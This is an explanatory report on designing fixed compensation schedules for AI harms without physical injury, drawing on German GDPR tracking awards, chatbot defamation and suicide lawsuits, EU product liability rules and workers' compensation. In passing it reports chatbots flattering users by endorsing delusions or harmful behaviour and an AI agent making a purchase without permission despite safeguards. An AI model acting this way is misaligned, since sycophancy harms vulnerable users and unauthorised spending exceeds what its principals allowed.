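# Fixed compensation schedules for AI harms without physical injury

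## What a compensation schedule is and which AI harms it would price

A compensation schedule is a published list that fixes in advance the sum, or narrow range, payable for each category of harm. The sum for a category is called its tariff amount. Workers' compensation laws have long used schedules to set payments for a lost finger or eye, and some European countries use them to compensate people hurt in road accidents. The injured person shows that the injury belongs to a listed category and receives the listed sum, without having to argue how much the injury is worth.

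Existing compensation schedules mainly cover physical injuries. AI systems can also cause other kinds of harm. A chatbot can ruin someone's reputation, reveal a secret or worsen a mental illness. Most of the resulting loss is non-economic damage (called non-material damage in European law), which is harm with no bill or market price, such as distress, lost reputation or lost privacy. Courts already award money for such harm case by case. A schedule would replace those individual valuations with a list of fixed amounts, which would affect both what injured people receive and how much developers spend on preventing harm.

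### How a schedule differs from caps, fines and other fixed sums

Several other legal devices put a fixed number on wrongdoing, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. A letting agent asks a chatbot about an applicant called Maria Lind, and the chatbot falsely answers that she has a conviction for fraud. The agent discovers the mistake a week later and rents her the flat. She loses no money, but she spends the week frightened and ashamed. In this example, a judge who heard all the evidence would award her $8,000. The figures in the table are also invented.

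| Device | What it fixes | What happens to Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation schedule | The amount for each category of harm | The entry "false accusation of a crime, one reader" carries $6,000, and she receives $6,000 |
| Cap | The most that a court may award | A cap of $5,000 cuts her award to $5,000; a cap of $250,000 changes nothing |
| Floor | The least that a court may award | A floor of $10,000 raises her award to $10,000; a floor of $1,000 changes nothing |
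| Statutory damages | A sum per person or per violation, with no need to prove the size of the loss | She can claim $1,000 without evidence of her distress |
| Contractual penalty | What one party to a contract owes the other for a breach | The chatbot company pays the letting agency $2,000; she receives nothing |
| Regulator's fine | What a firm pays the state for breaking a rule | The company pays the treasury $15,000; she receives nothing |

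Caps and floors limit awards but leave the court to set the amount between them. Most American states had capped awards for pain and suffering in some form by the time of Avraham's critical review, *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages* (2006). Avraham argues that a high cap has little effect because most of the money goes to small claims. A low cap cuts the awards of the worst injured, such as people with brain damage or paralysis, and removes a firm's reason to spend more on avoiding severe injuries than on avoiding moderate ones. In 1989, Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein proposed something much closer to a schedule, with separate floors and ceilings that varied with the severity of the injury and the victim's age. If a floor and its ceiling were equal, they would set a fixed amount. No state had adopted the plan when Avraham wrote. Most schedules do use its basic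 step of grouping harms of similar gravity into severity bands, so that a week's fright and a lost career receive different amounts.

Statutory damages look most like the fixed amounts in a compensation schedule, and some chatbot laws already include them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes the remedy in the state's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which are systems built for sustained, humanlike conversation. An injured person can recover actual damages, meaning provable losses, or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon has copied the formula, according to the law firm Orrick, while Washington relies on its general consumer protection statute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026). The $1,000 does not vary with the severity of the harm, so a user who spent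 a month in hospital starts from the same figure as one who lost a night's sleep. The user who went to hospital must prove the larger loss in court, which a schedule is meant to make unnecessary.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, has drafted a model bill that sets damages at $100 to $750 per user per incident, or actual damages if they are greater. Legislators can also combine fixed amounts, caps and multipliers. According to Fair Observer, AB 2, a California bill on social media, sets damages at $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages if that is more.

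Most of the American chatbot bills behind the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) would rely on state attorneys general and civil penalties, and fewer would let victims sue. In its April 2026 version, California's AB 2023 would have let public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A harmed child would have had to sue separately for actual damages. California's governor signed a set of chatbot and social media bills that September (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Oregon allowed only private suits and gave the attorney general no role, according to the law firm Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law*. Fines can make developers careful, but victims receive none of the money. Contracts don't compensate people who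 never used the chatbot either, including many of those it defames.

### Harm to reputation, privacy and mental health

Lind's case, in which a chatbot falsely states that a named person committed a crime, is an example of harm to reputation. American libel law has long accepted that such harm may involve no financial loss, and in most states a libelled person need not prove any, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy explains. But when a private person sues over a matter of public concern and can show only carelessness, the constitutional protection of speech requires them to prove damage to reputation, along with financial loss or distress.

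A privacy harm might begin when a woman asks a chatbot about her neighbour. The model gives his home address and infers, from forum posts he wrote years ago, that he has been treated for alcoholism. Both facts are true, so he has no claim in libel. Data protection lawyers call part of his harm loss of control, meaning that he no longer decides who holds and uses his data. He may suffer it before anybody reads the answer. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces privacy risks to three moments: when developers gather data to build a system, when users confide in it, and when somebody uses AI to collect and process new information about people.

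Suppose a man with bipolar disorder talks every night to a companion chatbot. When he writes that his neighbours are spying on him, it agrees, and within a month he has stopped taking his medication and relapsed. The California committee's analysis attributes such agreement to training on human feedback, which pushes models towards answers that confirm what users already believe. It cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. Users came to trust the flattering systems more, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the flaw. Several families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers. Courts have established ways to value death and bodily injury, so a relapse without physical injury would be harder for a schedule to price.

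### What the missing injury takes away

Schedules for bodily injury depend on doctors to grade the damage. The nine-point scale of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which researchers use to compare American injury awards, runs from "emotional only" at 1, through the loss of a limb at 6, to death at 9. Lind's week of shame, the neighbour's exposure and the man's relapse would probably all sit at 1, whether the effects lasted a week or ten years. Health economists use a finer measure, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. A year of severe depression has a QALY value, but a false accusation that leaves its victim well has no obvious one.

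Without physical injury, there are also often no treatment bills, which are a common basis for valuing pain. Under Avraham's proposal, juries would multiply the plaintiff's medical costs by a factor that depends on age and use the result as a starting point for pain and suffering damages. Lind has no medical costs, so the starting point would be zero. The man who relapsed may have some, so the method would work for him to some extent, but it would pay least to people who could not afford a psychiatrist.

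The event itself can also be hard to prove. A car crash has a date, a place and often witnesses, but Curl and Rozenshtein point out that psychological cases offer little of this evidence. An observer can confuse heavy use with addiction, and the company under suspicion often holds the only records of what the user did and for how long. Other things in a person's life also affect mental health, so a claimant who is ill and has used the chatbot may still be unable to connect the two. The event is easier to prove in reputation cases, provided that somebody kept the text of the false statement. Privacy cases may be the hardest, because the neighbour will probably never learn that the conversation took place.

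AI can also harm many more people at once. A newspaper libel typically concerns one person and reaches many readers, while a chatbot can produce a different false statement about each of a million people, and each statement may have only one reader. The harm to each victim is often too small to justify a lawyer, so most cases never reach a court. A schedule would make small claims cheap to bring, and the total owed could then grow very quickly. At $500 each, two million victims of one flaw would be owed $1 billion.

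### What damages are for

Damages, the money a court orders a wrongdoer to pay, compensate victims and give potential wrongdoers a reason to take care. Under good rules, they also settle disputes cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi combined these aims into a single goal, which Avraham adopts: to minimize the total cost of injuries, prevention and administration while still treating like cases alike.

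Compensation is supposed to put victims in the position they would have been in without the wrong. Lost wages are fairly easy to calculate, but the sum for distress is so uncertain that some scholars doubt whether courts should award anything for it. They argue that few people would choose to buy insurance against pain and suffering, and that liability forces everybody to buy it through higher prices. Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and Avraham's experiments suggest that people do want some cover. The dispute matters for AI because subscribers would pay for a schedule through their fees, and some of the money would go to people like Lind who never subscribed.

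Whether a schedule induces developers to take care depends on what they expect to pay. Precaution is any costly step a developer takes to make harm rarer or milder, such as adding a filter that stops a chatbot from describing criminal records without a source. Expected liability is the average amount a developer pays per harmful incident. It equals the tariff amount multiplied by the claim rate, which is the share of harmful incidents that end in a payment by the developer. If the tariff amount is $6,000 and one victim in twenty collects, expected liability is $300. A filter that costs $400 for each false accusation it prevents would then lose the company money, even though each accusation does $8,000 worth of harm.

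The strongest argument for schedules is that they cost less to administer. By one estimate that Avraham cites, administration takes up to fifty cents of every dollar in the American liability system, against five cents in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. Part of the expense comes from arguing over pain and suffering. In the jury awards that Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein studied, awards for the most serious permanent injuries ran from about $147,000 to $18.1 million, and lawyers who cannot predict an award will probably find it harder to settle. A published schedule removes most of that uncertainty. But a schedule with low amounts would also be cheap to run, and it would pay victims too little and give firms less reason to be careful. Tran (2025) argues in *Who Foots the Bill?* that one payment need not serve both purposes, since the state can compensate victims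 while other rules keep firms careful.

### Who has to pay, and on what ground

A schedule sets the amount, and a separate rule decides when a developer owes it. Under fault liability, the victim must show that the developer was careless. Strict liability makes the developer liable for harm it caused, whether or not it was careless. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, a bill from February 2026, would apply strict liability to any injury that a chatbot causes its user. Soyer and Tettenborn, in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, propose strict liability for death and personal injury and a special fault-based regime for harm to dignity or reputation.

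Fault is hard to prove against AI developers because even careful ones cause harm. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorized purchases. Tran argues that it is unfair to hold developers strictly liable for every result because they cannot fully predict or control what their systems do. This is a stronger argument against blaming developers than against making them pay. A company that cannot foresee a particular false statement can still measure how often its chatbot makes false statements, and it decides whether to release the product.

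A no-fault scheme is a fund or insurance system that pays victims without determining who was at fault. Because the fund pays, each developer has less reason to be careful. The usual correction is experience rating, which sets a firm's insurance premium based on its past claims.

As of late 2026, no general schedule for these three AI harms appears to exist, either in law or as a published proposal. Haykel argues that a no-fault fund for AI agents would depend on schedules for different categories of harm, such as unauthorised transactions and disruption to business, but drafts none. Tran leaves the detailed design of a fund to individual countries. Bills on faked images and voices tend to leave the amount open. Ryan, Vance and Boley, in *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*, describe a Virginia proposal that would extend defamation law to such fakes and let victims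 claim actual and punitive damages. Haykel sees data as a critical bottleneck, since nobody has good enough records of how often AI agents cause each kind of harm, and how badly, to work out what a fund should collect or pay. So far, judges and juries have set most awards for damage to reputation, loss of privacy and distress one claimant at a time.

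## How courts price these harms case by case

In Germany, thousands of people have sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over the same tracking software. The defendant, the technology and the law barely change between cases, so differences in the awards come from the claimants' circumstances or the judges. Courts have decided far fewer cases about false statements by AI or about mental harm, and several of the best-known suits ended in confidential settlements.

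### The German tracking cases

Meta Business Tools is code that companies build into their websites and apps, and it sends Meta a record of what visitors do there. *Ansprüche aufgrund der Nutzung von Drittanbieter-Tools durch Plattformbetreiber* (2025), a judgment of the higher regional court (Oberlandesgericht, or OLG) in Munich, lists newspapers, online pharmacies and dating services among the sites that use it, as well as pages about cancer, fertility treatment and alcohol dependence. Users can stop Meta from personalizing advertisements with the data, but not from receiving it. The OLG in Naumburg found that until November 2023 Meta could follow every click, search and purchase on thousands of sites and apps, even when people had not logged in to Facebook or Instagram, according to its press release *Schadensersatz wegen unerlaubter Datenverarbeitung durch Meta* (2026).

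The claimants rely on Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles anyone who suffers damage from a breach of it to compensation. They claim mainly for loss of control over their data. By mid-November 2026, appeal courts had made at least the awards listed below. Several of the figures come from a Brandenburg judgment that surveys the other courts' decisions. *OLG Brandenburg* (Albrecht, 2026), a post on a German lawyer's blog, reprints the passage.

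| Appeal court | Date of judgment | Award per claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 14th panel | 18 December 2025 | €750 |
| Dresden, 4th panel | 3 February 2026 | €1,500 in each of four cases |
| Naumburg, 9th panel | 5 February 2026 | €1,200 and €1,250 |
| Jena, 3rd panel | 2 March 2026 | €3,000 |
| Hamm, 8th panel | 9 March and 24 June 2026 | €1,500 each time |
| Dresden, 10th panel | 13 April 2026 | €1,500 |
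| Stuttgart, 4th panel | 29 April 2026 | €500 in each of two cases |
| Munich, 36th panel | 26 June 2026 | €1,500 |
| Brandenburg, 11th panel | 15 July 2026 | €500 |
| Brandenburg, 4th panel | 5 August 2026 | €2,000 |
| Hamm, 22nd panel | 28 September 2026 | €750 |
| Schleswig, 9th panel | 11 November 2026 | €1,600 |

Trial court awards have varied more widely. Leipzig awarded €5,000 in July 2025, according to *Thuringia's court hits Meta with €3,000 damages for tracking without consent* (2026), an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land. Freiburg awarded €500 in August 2026 (Albrecht, *LG Freiburg*, 2026), and at least one Bavarian court dismissed a similar claim. The regional courts in Mainz and Ellwangen reportedly made awards of €10,000, but in March 2026 PPC Land still described the Leipzig award as the highest.

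### Which differences reflect the facts

Judges in these cases start from a November 2024 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about an earlier leak of Facebook data. When loss of control over personal data is the only harm a claimant has proved, a court must consider how sensitive the data are, what people normally use them for, who received them, how long the loss of control lasted, and whether the claimant can regain control, for example by changing a phone number. The Federal Court did not assign weights to these factors.

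The judges in Schleswig awarded €1,600 to a doctor who researched online both for work and privately, and who had used his Facebook account since the GDPR took effect. They inferred that Meta had processed a large amount of his data, some of it possibly sensitive (reprinted in Albrecht, *OLG Schleswig*, 2026). The 11th panel in Brandenburg awarded €500 to a woman who used streaming services and loyalty cards, and who accepted cookies when the alternative was to pay for an article. She had noticed no fraud, slept normally and had not needed a doctor. The panel reasoned that losing control of her data affected her less than it would somebody who hardly shares any (reprinted in Albrecht, *OLG Brandenburg*, 2026).

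Heavy internet use therefore raised one award and lowered the other. Each argument makes sense, since a person who does more online gives Meta more to collect, and a person who shares data freely may mind the collection less. But the Federal Court's factors do not establish which effect counts for more, so each panel had to choose.

Other gaps have more to do with how judges value the same harm than with differences between claimants. Three weeks after the €500 award, another Brandenburg panel awarded €2,000. It stressed that the claimant could not know what Meta had collected about her private life, and that tracking of this kind can make a person feel constantly watched. Both points apply to almost everyone the software tracks. The panel also said that the €500 awarded in Stuttgart and the €750 awarded in Munich were too low, and looked instead to courts that had awarded between €1,200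 and €3,000.

The OLG München awarded €750 to a claimant after finding that Meta had processed sensitive data about her and accepting that her anxiety disorder made the loss of control weigh more heavily on her. In Dresden, four Instagram users received €1,500 each, and the judges required no proof of distress, or even proof that the users had visited a site with the tracking code, according to the press release OLG Dresden's *Meta Konzern zu Schadensersatz und Unterlassung verurteilt* (2026). A second Dresden panel then confirmed the same sum for another user, according to PPC Land's *Dresden court hits Meta with €1,500 GDPR fine over Instagram tracking* (2026). Dresden in effect has its own tariff amount. Elsewhere the result can depend on which panel hears the case. In Brandenburg, Hamm and Munich, awards from two panels of the same court have differed by a factor of two or more.

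The Federal Court could make awards uniform but does not appear to have ruled on damages in the tracking cases. The Schleswig judges, writing in November 2026, still took their factors from the 2024 decision. The courts in Munich and Jena allowed appeals to the Federal Court, while those in Dresden and Naumburg refused. In Naumburg the sums were too small for the losing side to challenge the refusal, so cases with small awards can fail to reach the Federal Court. PPC Land puts the number of pending claims at about 10,000. Meta would owe €5 million at €500 per claim and €30 million at €3,000 per claim.

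Uncertainty about the size of an award also costs claimants money. The woman in Munich demanded at least €5,000. The trial court gave her €250 and the appeal judges raised that to €750, but they still made her pay 70% of the costs of the first trial. They also refused her interest because she had demanded far more than she was due. She would have known what to ask for if there had been a published amount.

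### What Article 82 allows a court to count

The EU's Court of Justice set the main rules for compensation under the GDPR in 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, which had guessed a man's political leanings from data such as where he lived. Claimants must prove that a breach caused them harm, but the harm need not be serious. The Court has since held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can qualify, without further consequences, if the claimant proves that it happened.

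There is little difference between proving a breach and proving a loss of control, and Meta tested the distinction in Hamm. It relied on a March 2026 ruling in which the EU court held that an unfounded fear of future misuse is not enough for compensation. According to Albrecht (2026) in *OLG Hamm*, the German judges answered that such cases concern the risk of misuse. They held that once a claimant has proved loss of control, that loss is the damage, and fear can only make it larger. The law firm Loschelder adds in its *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) that claimants cannot recover for uncertainty they caused themselves, and that a company may owe compensation simply for refusing a person's valid request to see their data.

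The EU court has ruled that Article 82 damages may only compensate, not punish or deter, so judges must ignore how serious the breach was, how often the company repeated it against the same person, and whether it acted deliberately. One reason the Brandenburg panel gave for awarding no more than €500 was that a larger sum would have come close to a deterrent penalty.

Under the rule, a court applying any schedule built on Article 82 could not raise the tariff amount above the harm to make up for victims who never collect. Regulators' fines would have to provide the rest of the incentive to prevent harm.

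### Why €100 in one case and €50,000 in another

Between 2018 and 2019, outsiders used automated tools to gather the data of Facebook users, about six million of them in Germany, according to Reuters' *Facebook users in Germany can seek compensation for 2018–2019 data misuse* (2024). Germany's Federal Court held that the users' loss of control over their data justified damages without proof of financial loss, and suggested that about €100 could be enough.

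At the other extreme, the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission in October 2025 to pay a Greek researcher €50,000. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, had issued a press release about suspected fraud in a research project. The release did not name her but gave enough detail for journalists to identify her. The case arose partly under a separate data protection regulation that binds EU institutions.

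A public accusation of fraud by an official body does more damage than the leak of a phone number. Comparing the leak with the tracking cases is harder. The scraped Facebook data ended up on the open internet, whereas the Munich judges noted that the tracking data had reached only Meta and its partners. Judged by how widely the data spread, the leak should have led to more compensation than the tracking, but the award was a fifth of the lowest appeal award for tracking. The courts evidently regard a record of someone's browsing as much more revealing than a phone number. The drafters of a schedule would have to state that ranking explicitly and defend it.

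The OLAF award resembles damages for libel, which German law sets under separate rules. For serious attacks on a person's dignity or honour, such as invented press stories about Princess Caroline of Monaco, courts may weigh the publisher's motive and degree of fault, the reach of the story, and the lasting harm to reputation. The OLG München considered applying these rules to its claimant but declined, because her data had not become public and the intrusion did not touch the core of her private life. A single schedule for privacy and reputation would therefore need either one rule on fault or two sets of entries.

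### False statements by AI

The first well-known American libel case against a chatbot company ended with no award. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, and the chatbot answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. The journalist found that the answer was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. The judge held that a reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

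Maria Lind would have a better claim, because the letting agent believed the chatbot for a week. A schedule entry for "false accusation of a crime, one reader" would treat the two cases the same unless it also specified whether the reader believed the statement.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025. It alleges that the AI summaries above Google's search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. The company estimates its losses at between $110 million and $210 million. That estimate depends heavily on lost business, which an accountant can check, so a schedule for non-economic damage would leave that part of the claim to the court.

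In May 2026, a regional court in Munich took a stricter view of responsibility. Two publishers had sued over AI search summaries that falsely linked them to fraud, and the court treated the summaries as the operator's own statements. The operator therefore lost the protection that search engines normally have for content written by others. *German Court Holds Search Engines Liable for AI-Generated Errors* (2026) describes the ruling, which was not yet final that June. If higher courts agree, German victims will find it much easier than Walters did to establish liability, and the question of how much to award for each false sentence will become more pressing.

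### Mental harm

Most of what the public knows about chatbots and mental harm comes from allegations in lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son became dependent on one of the chatbots before he died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit proceed, ruling that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

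The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies causing his death and argues that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to help. Seven more suits followed that November. Some of these claimants are alive and allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Their cases are the closest to the hypothetical case of the man with bipolar disorder.

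Litigation over social media has gone further. A young Californian woman alleged that several companies had built their apps to be addictive and had worsened her depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok settled with her for undisclosed sums in January 2026, shortly before the trial. Meta and YouTube went to trial, and in March a Los Angeles jury found them negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages. That award is one valuation of one person's illness. The settlement sums, if disclosed, would be useful evidence for anybody drafting a schedule, because they reflect what informed parties thought a claim was worth.

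### What the new European product rules cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, including software and AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized harm to psychological health), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. Privacy breaches, discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves, and the directive does not list harm to reputation among the damage it covers.

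The man who relapsed could therefore bring a claim if a doctor confirmed his illness, while Lind and the neighbour whose alcoholism treatment the chatbot revealed could not. He would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused his relapse, although a court may presume either point when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive sets no amounts, so national law decides how much, if anything, he receives for the distress that accompanies his illness, and the same relapse could lead to different awards in different countries.

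The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal the European Commission made in 2022, would have helped people like Lind and the neighbour by making it easier to prove fault and causation in ordinary negligence claims over AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Article 82 and national law remain the main routes to compensation for harm to privacy and reputation.

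### Why jurors agree on the wrong and differ on the sum

Awards for non-economic damage varied widely long before AI. In *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort* (1989), Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein found that the severity of the injury, graded on the nine-point insurance scale, explained only about two-fifths of the variation in American jury awards. They proposed three ways to reduce the remaining variation: a table with a fixed amount for each combination of severity and age, a set of standard injury descriptions with values that jurors could consult but would not have to follow, and a system of floors and ceilings on awards.

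The standard descriptions look easiest to adapt to harms without physical injury because they do not require a doctor to grade the harm, and a drafter could write one for a false accusation or a leaked diagnosis. The Brandenburg panel that awarded €2,000 did something similar when it compared its case with other courts' awards, but the comparison was difficult because those awards were inconsistent.

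In *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1998), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade looked for the source of such disagreement. They gave about 900 jury-eligible Texans descriptions of injuries from dangerous products. Some rated how outrageous the company's conduct was, others rated how severely the company deserved punishment, and others set punitive damages in dollars. Men and women, rich and poor, largely agreed on the ratings, but the dollar awards were erratic.

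The difference in scales explains this. A rating scale has a top, a bottom and labels in between, so people use it in much the same way. A dollar scale starts at zero and has no top, and the jurors had no reference case to show them what an ordinary award looked like. Two jurors can agree that one case is twice as bad as another, yet one starts from $50,000 and the other from $1 million. The paper compares this to experiments in which people judge the brightness of lights with numbers of their own choosing. They rank the lights alike, but their numbers differ enormously.

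The study concerned punitive damages, which Article 82 excludes, and it tested lay people, whereas professional judges decided the German cases. The German awards still fit the pattern. All the appeal courts in the table found that Meta had broken the law and that users had lost control of their data, but their awards differed sixfold.

Sunstein and his colleagues suggested that jurors should rate each case and that a formula fixed in advance by law should convert the rating into dollars. Somebody would have to choose that formula, though, and even perfect agreement about which harms are worse would not settle how much to award for the worst.

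## How workers' compensation schedules work and what they did to safety

American state legislatures had to set fixed payments for workplace injuries when they created workers' compensation early in the twentieth century. Wisconsin's scheme began in 1911 and Alabama's in 1920. Mississippi was the last state to adopt one, in 1948. Because states switched at different times and chose different amounts, economists could compare accident rates before and after the change, and between more and less generous states. These comparisons are probably the best evidence on whether fixed payments make firms more careful.

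### What workers and employers gave up

Before workers' compensation laws, an injured worker usually had to sue and prove that the employer had been careless. Even then, the employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had also been careless, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job. Workers' compensation removed the question of fault. The New York State Senate's *Liability for compensation*, the central rule of that state's scheme, requires employers to pay for injuries at work "without regard to fault". There are a few exceptions, such as when the worker's own drunkenness was the only cause.

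In return, workers lose the right to sue. Under the New York State Senate's *Alternative remedy* (2023), compensation replaces every other liability the employer would have had for the injury. If the employer has not arranged to cover its workers, an injured worker can sue for damages, and the employer cannot use any of the three old defences.

According to the Alabama Department of Workforce's *Basic Claim Handling Manual* (2025), the employer pays for medical treatment for life and, while the worker cannot work, two-thirds of the average weekly wage up to a maximum. Workers with permanent damage receive a further payment, but there is no separate payment for pain. Under the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-20-200*, ratings of permanent damage already include pain, so workers with a similar loss of function receive similar awards, whereas a jury could give more to a worker who suffers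 more. This part of the bargain is the hardest to apply to Maria Lind, the woman whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud, because she can claim only for distress.

### Working out one award

New York compensates workers for a lost body part with a fixed number of weekly payments. The New York State Senate's *Schedule in case of disability* (2023) sets 312 weeks for an arm, 244 for a hand, 75 for a thumb and 15 for a little finger. Each payment is two-thirds of the worker's average weekly wage, up to a maximum. The maximum is $1,281.50 for injuries between July 2026 and June 2027, according to *NY Workers' Comp Board Sets New Min, Max Weekly Benefits*, a notice from Big I New York, a trade association of insurance agents.

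Suppose a warehouse worker who earns $1,200 a week injures her shoulder in September 2026, and a doctor finds that she has permanently lost a quarter of the use of her arm.

- Two-thirds of $1,200 is $800, which is below the maximum.
- A quarter of 312 weeks is 78 weeks.
- 78 weeks at $800 comes to $62,400.

If she had lost the whole arm, she would receive $249,600. A colleague who earns $600 a week would receive half as much for the same loss, and anyone who earns $1,922.25 or more a week would receive $399,828. The schedule sets the amount for a whole arm, but the two sides can still argue about the percentage lost. If a second doctor put her loss at 30%, she would receive another $12,480.

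New York's legislature set a fixed number of weeks of compensation for the loss of even a single finger joint, but it set only a cap for facial scars. The state board may award whatever it considers "proper and equitable", up to $20,000. A scarred face changes how other people see someone, much as a damaged reputation does.

### The same arm in different states

Washington pays a flat sum regardless of wages. It sets an amount for impairment of the whole body and awards a percentage of it for each loss. For injuries from July 2026 that amount is $270,966.87, according to the law firm Emery Reddy's *Permanent Partial Disability Category Awards* (2026), and the award for an arm lost at the shoulder is 60% of it. Alabama, like New York, pays for a set number of weeks, but no more than $220 a week. A summary by the law firm Carr Allison (2026) lists 222 weeks for an arm. The table shows what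 two workers would receive for losing an arm in late 2026.

| State | Rule for an arm | Worker earning $600 a week | Worker earning $1,200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 312 weeks at two-thirds of the wage, up to $1,281.50 a week | $124,800 | $249,600 |
| Washington | Flat sum | $162,580 | $162,580 |
| Alabama | 222 weeks at two-thirds of the wage, up to $220 a week | $48,840 | $48,840 |

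In 2015 the investigative newsroom ProPublica made the same comparison for the whole country. *Workers' Compensation Benefits* (Groeger and Grabell, 2015) put the typical state's maximum for an arm at $169,878. The maximums ranged from $48,840 in Alabama to $859,634 in Nevada, according to VICE's *Nevada Is the Best State to Lose an Arm In*. The highest was almost eighteen times the lowest, compared with six times for the German appeal courts in the Meta cases. The two ranges are not quite comparable, because ProPublica calculated what the best-paid workers could receive, and most receive less, according to its note on method, *Workers' Comp Benefits*. Still, a schedule clearly makes awards consistent only within the jurisdiction of the legislature that wrote it. ProPublica's *Alabama Bill Would Increase Workers' Comp Benefits for Amputees* describes a man who received $45,000 after losing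 an arm at an Alabama feed mill, while another man, injured just across the border in Georgia, could receive more than $700,000 over his lifetime.

The $220 limit dates from 1985, and consumer prices have roughly tripled since then. A 2015 bill to raise it evidently failed, because the state's December 2025 manual still uses the same limit. Washington increases its amounts each year with consumer prices, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *PPD Awards Schedule*.

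### When the schedule misses the real loss

Roderick Harris was exposed to extreme cold while working for Lineage Logistics, a cold-storage company, and surgeons amputated parts of three of his fingers. An Alabama trial court found that the injuries had left him permanently and totally disabled. A worker with that finding would normally receive two-thirds of his wage for as long as the disability lasts, but fingers are on the schedule, so the court awarded Harris only the scheduled sums. The appeal court upheld the award in July 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Roderick Harris v. Lineage Logistics*). The state's supreme court had held in 1969 that the scheduled sum fully compensates the worker, including for lost ability to earn, and that any inadequacy was a matter for the legislature.

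Even if Harris had lost all three fingers completely, the entries for them would add up to 117 weeks, or $25,740. Alabama courts allow exceptions when the injury interferes with other parts of the body and when it causes severe pain, but Harris relied on neither.

A list of body parts is easy to apply because a finger is easy to identify, but losing a finger affects some people's lives far more than others'. Harm to reputation varies in the same way. An entry for "False accusation of a crime, one reader" would be easy to check against a saved conversation. The person who read the accusation against Lind was a letting agent who changed his mind within a week, but the entry would pay her the same amount if he had been the only employer in her town.

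### Mental injury with no bodily cause

Alabama counts a mental disorder as an injury only if a physical injury caused it. Other states do not require a physical injury, but counts of them differ. The Connecticut General Assembly (2023) counted 25 states that accept claims for purely mental injury from any kind of employee. Mondaq's *What Employers Need to Know About New York's Expansion of Workers' Compensation* counted 34 that cover mental injury to some extent and seven that exclude it. The blog Workers' Compensation (2026) counted 31, plus the District of Columbia, that allow claims without physical injury. Part of the difference probably comes from states that cover only some occupations, such as firefighters and paramedics. Many states that cover all occupations still require unusual stress or a particular kind of event. Connecticut's survey listed Ohio and Colorado among the states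 that limited claims to very specific circumstances, such as being the victim of a violent crime or seeing somebody die.

New York's current rule on mental injuries at work took effect in June 2025, replacing a version the governor had signed six months earlier, according to the New York State Workers' Compensation Board's *Mental injury legislation*. A worker needs medical evidence, consistent with the standard American diagnostic manual, of post-traumatic stress disorder, acute stress disorder or major depressive disorder. The worker must also show that the illness arose from extraordinary stress caused by one or more distinct events at work. The board can no longer reject a claim on the grounds that the stress was no worse than normal for the workplace. Risk & Insurance's *Defining 'Extraordinary'* reports that the word "extraordinary" caused confusion at first.

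New Zealand also requires a triggering event for mental injury claims. Its national accident scheme, which covers everyone and largely replaces injury lawsuits, pays for mental injury that follows a physical injury, certain sexual crimes or, since 2008, a single traumatic event at work.

The hypothetical man whose companion chatbot confirmed his delusions would have a weak claim under these rules. His relapse built up over a month of conversations, none of which may stand out as a distinct event, and bipolar disorder is not one of New York's three diagnoses. A rule that suits a paramedic after a fatal crash would exclude many people whom chatbots harm. Without such a rule, though, a scheme would have to separate the chatbot's effects from those of everything else that happened to the man that month.

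Coverage can also disadvantage workers. Because compensation is the only remedy, workers whose mental injuries are covered can no longer sue over them in most circumstances. The law firm Littler's *New York Significantly Expands Workers' Compensation Coverage* made this point about the earlier version of New York's rule.

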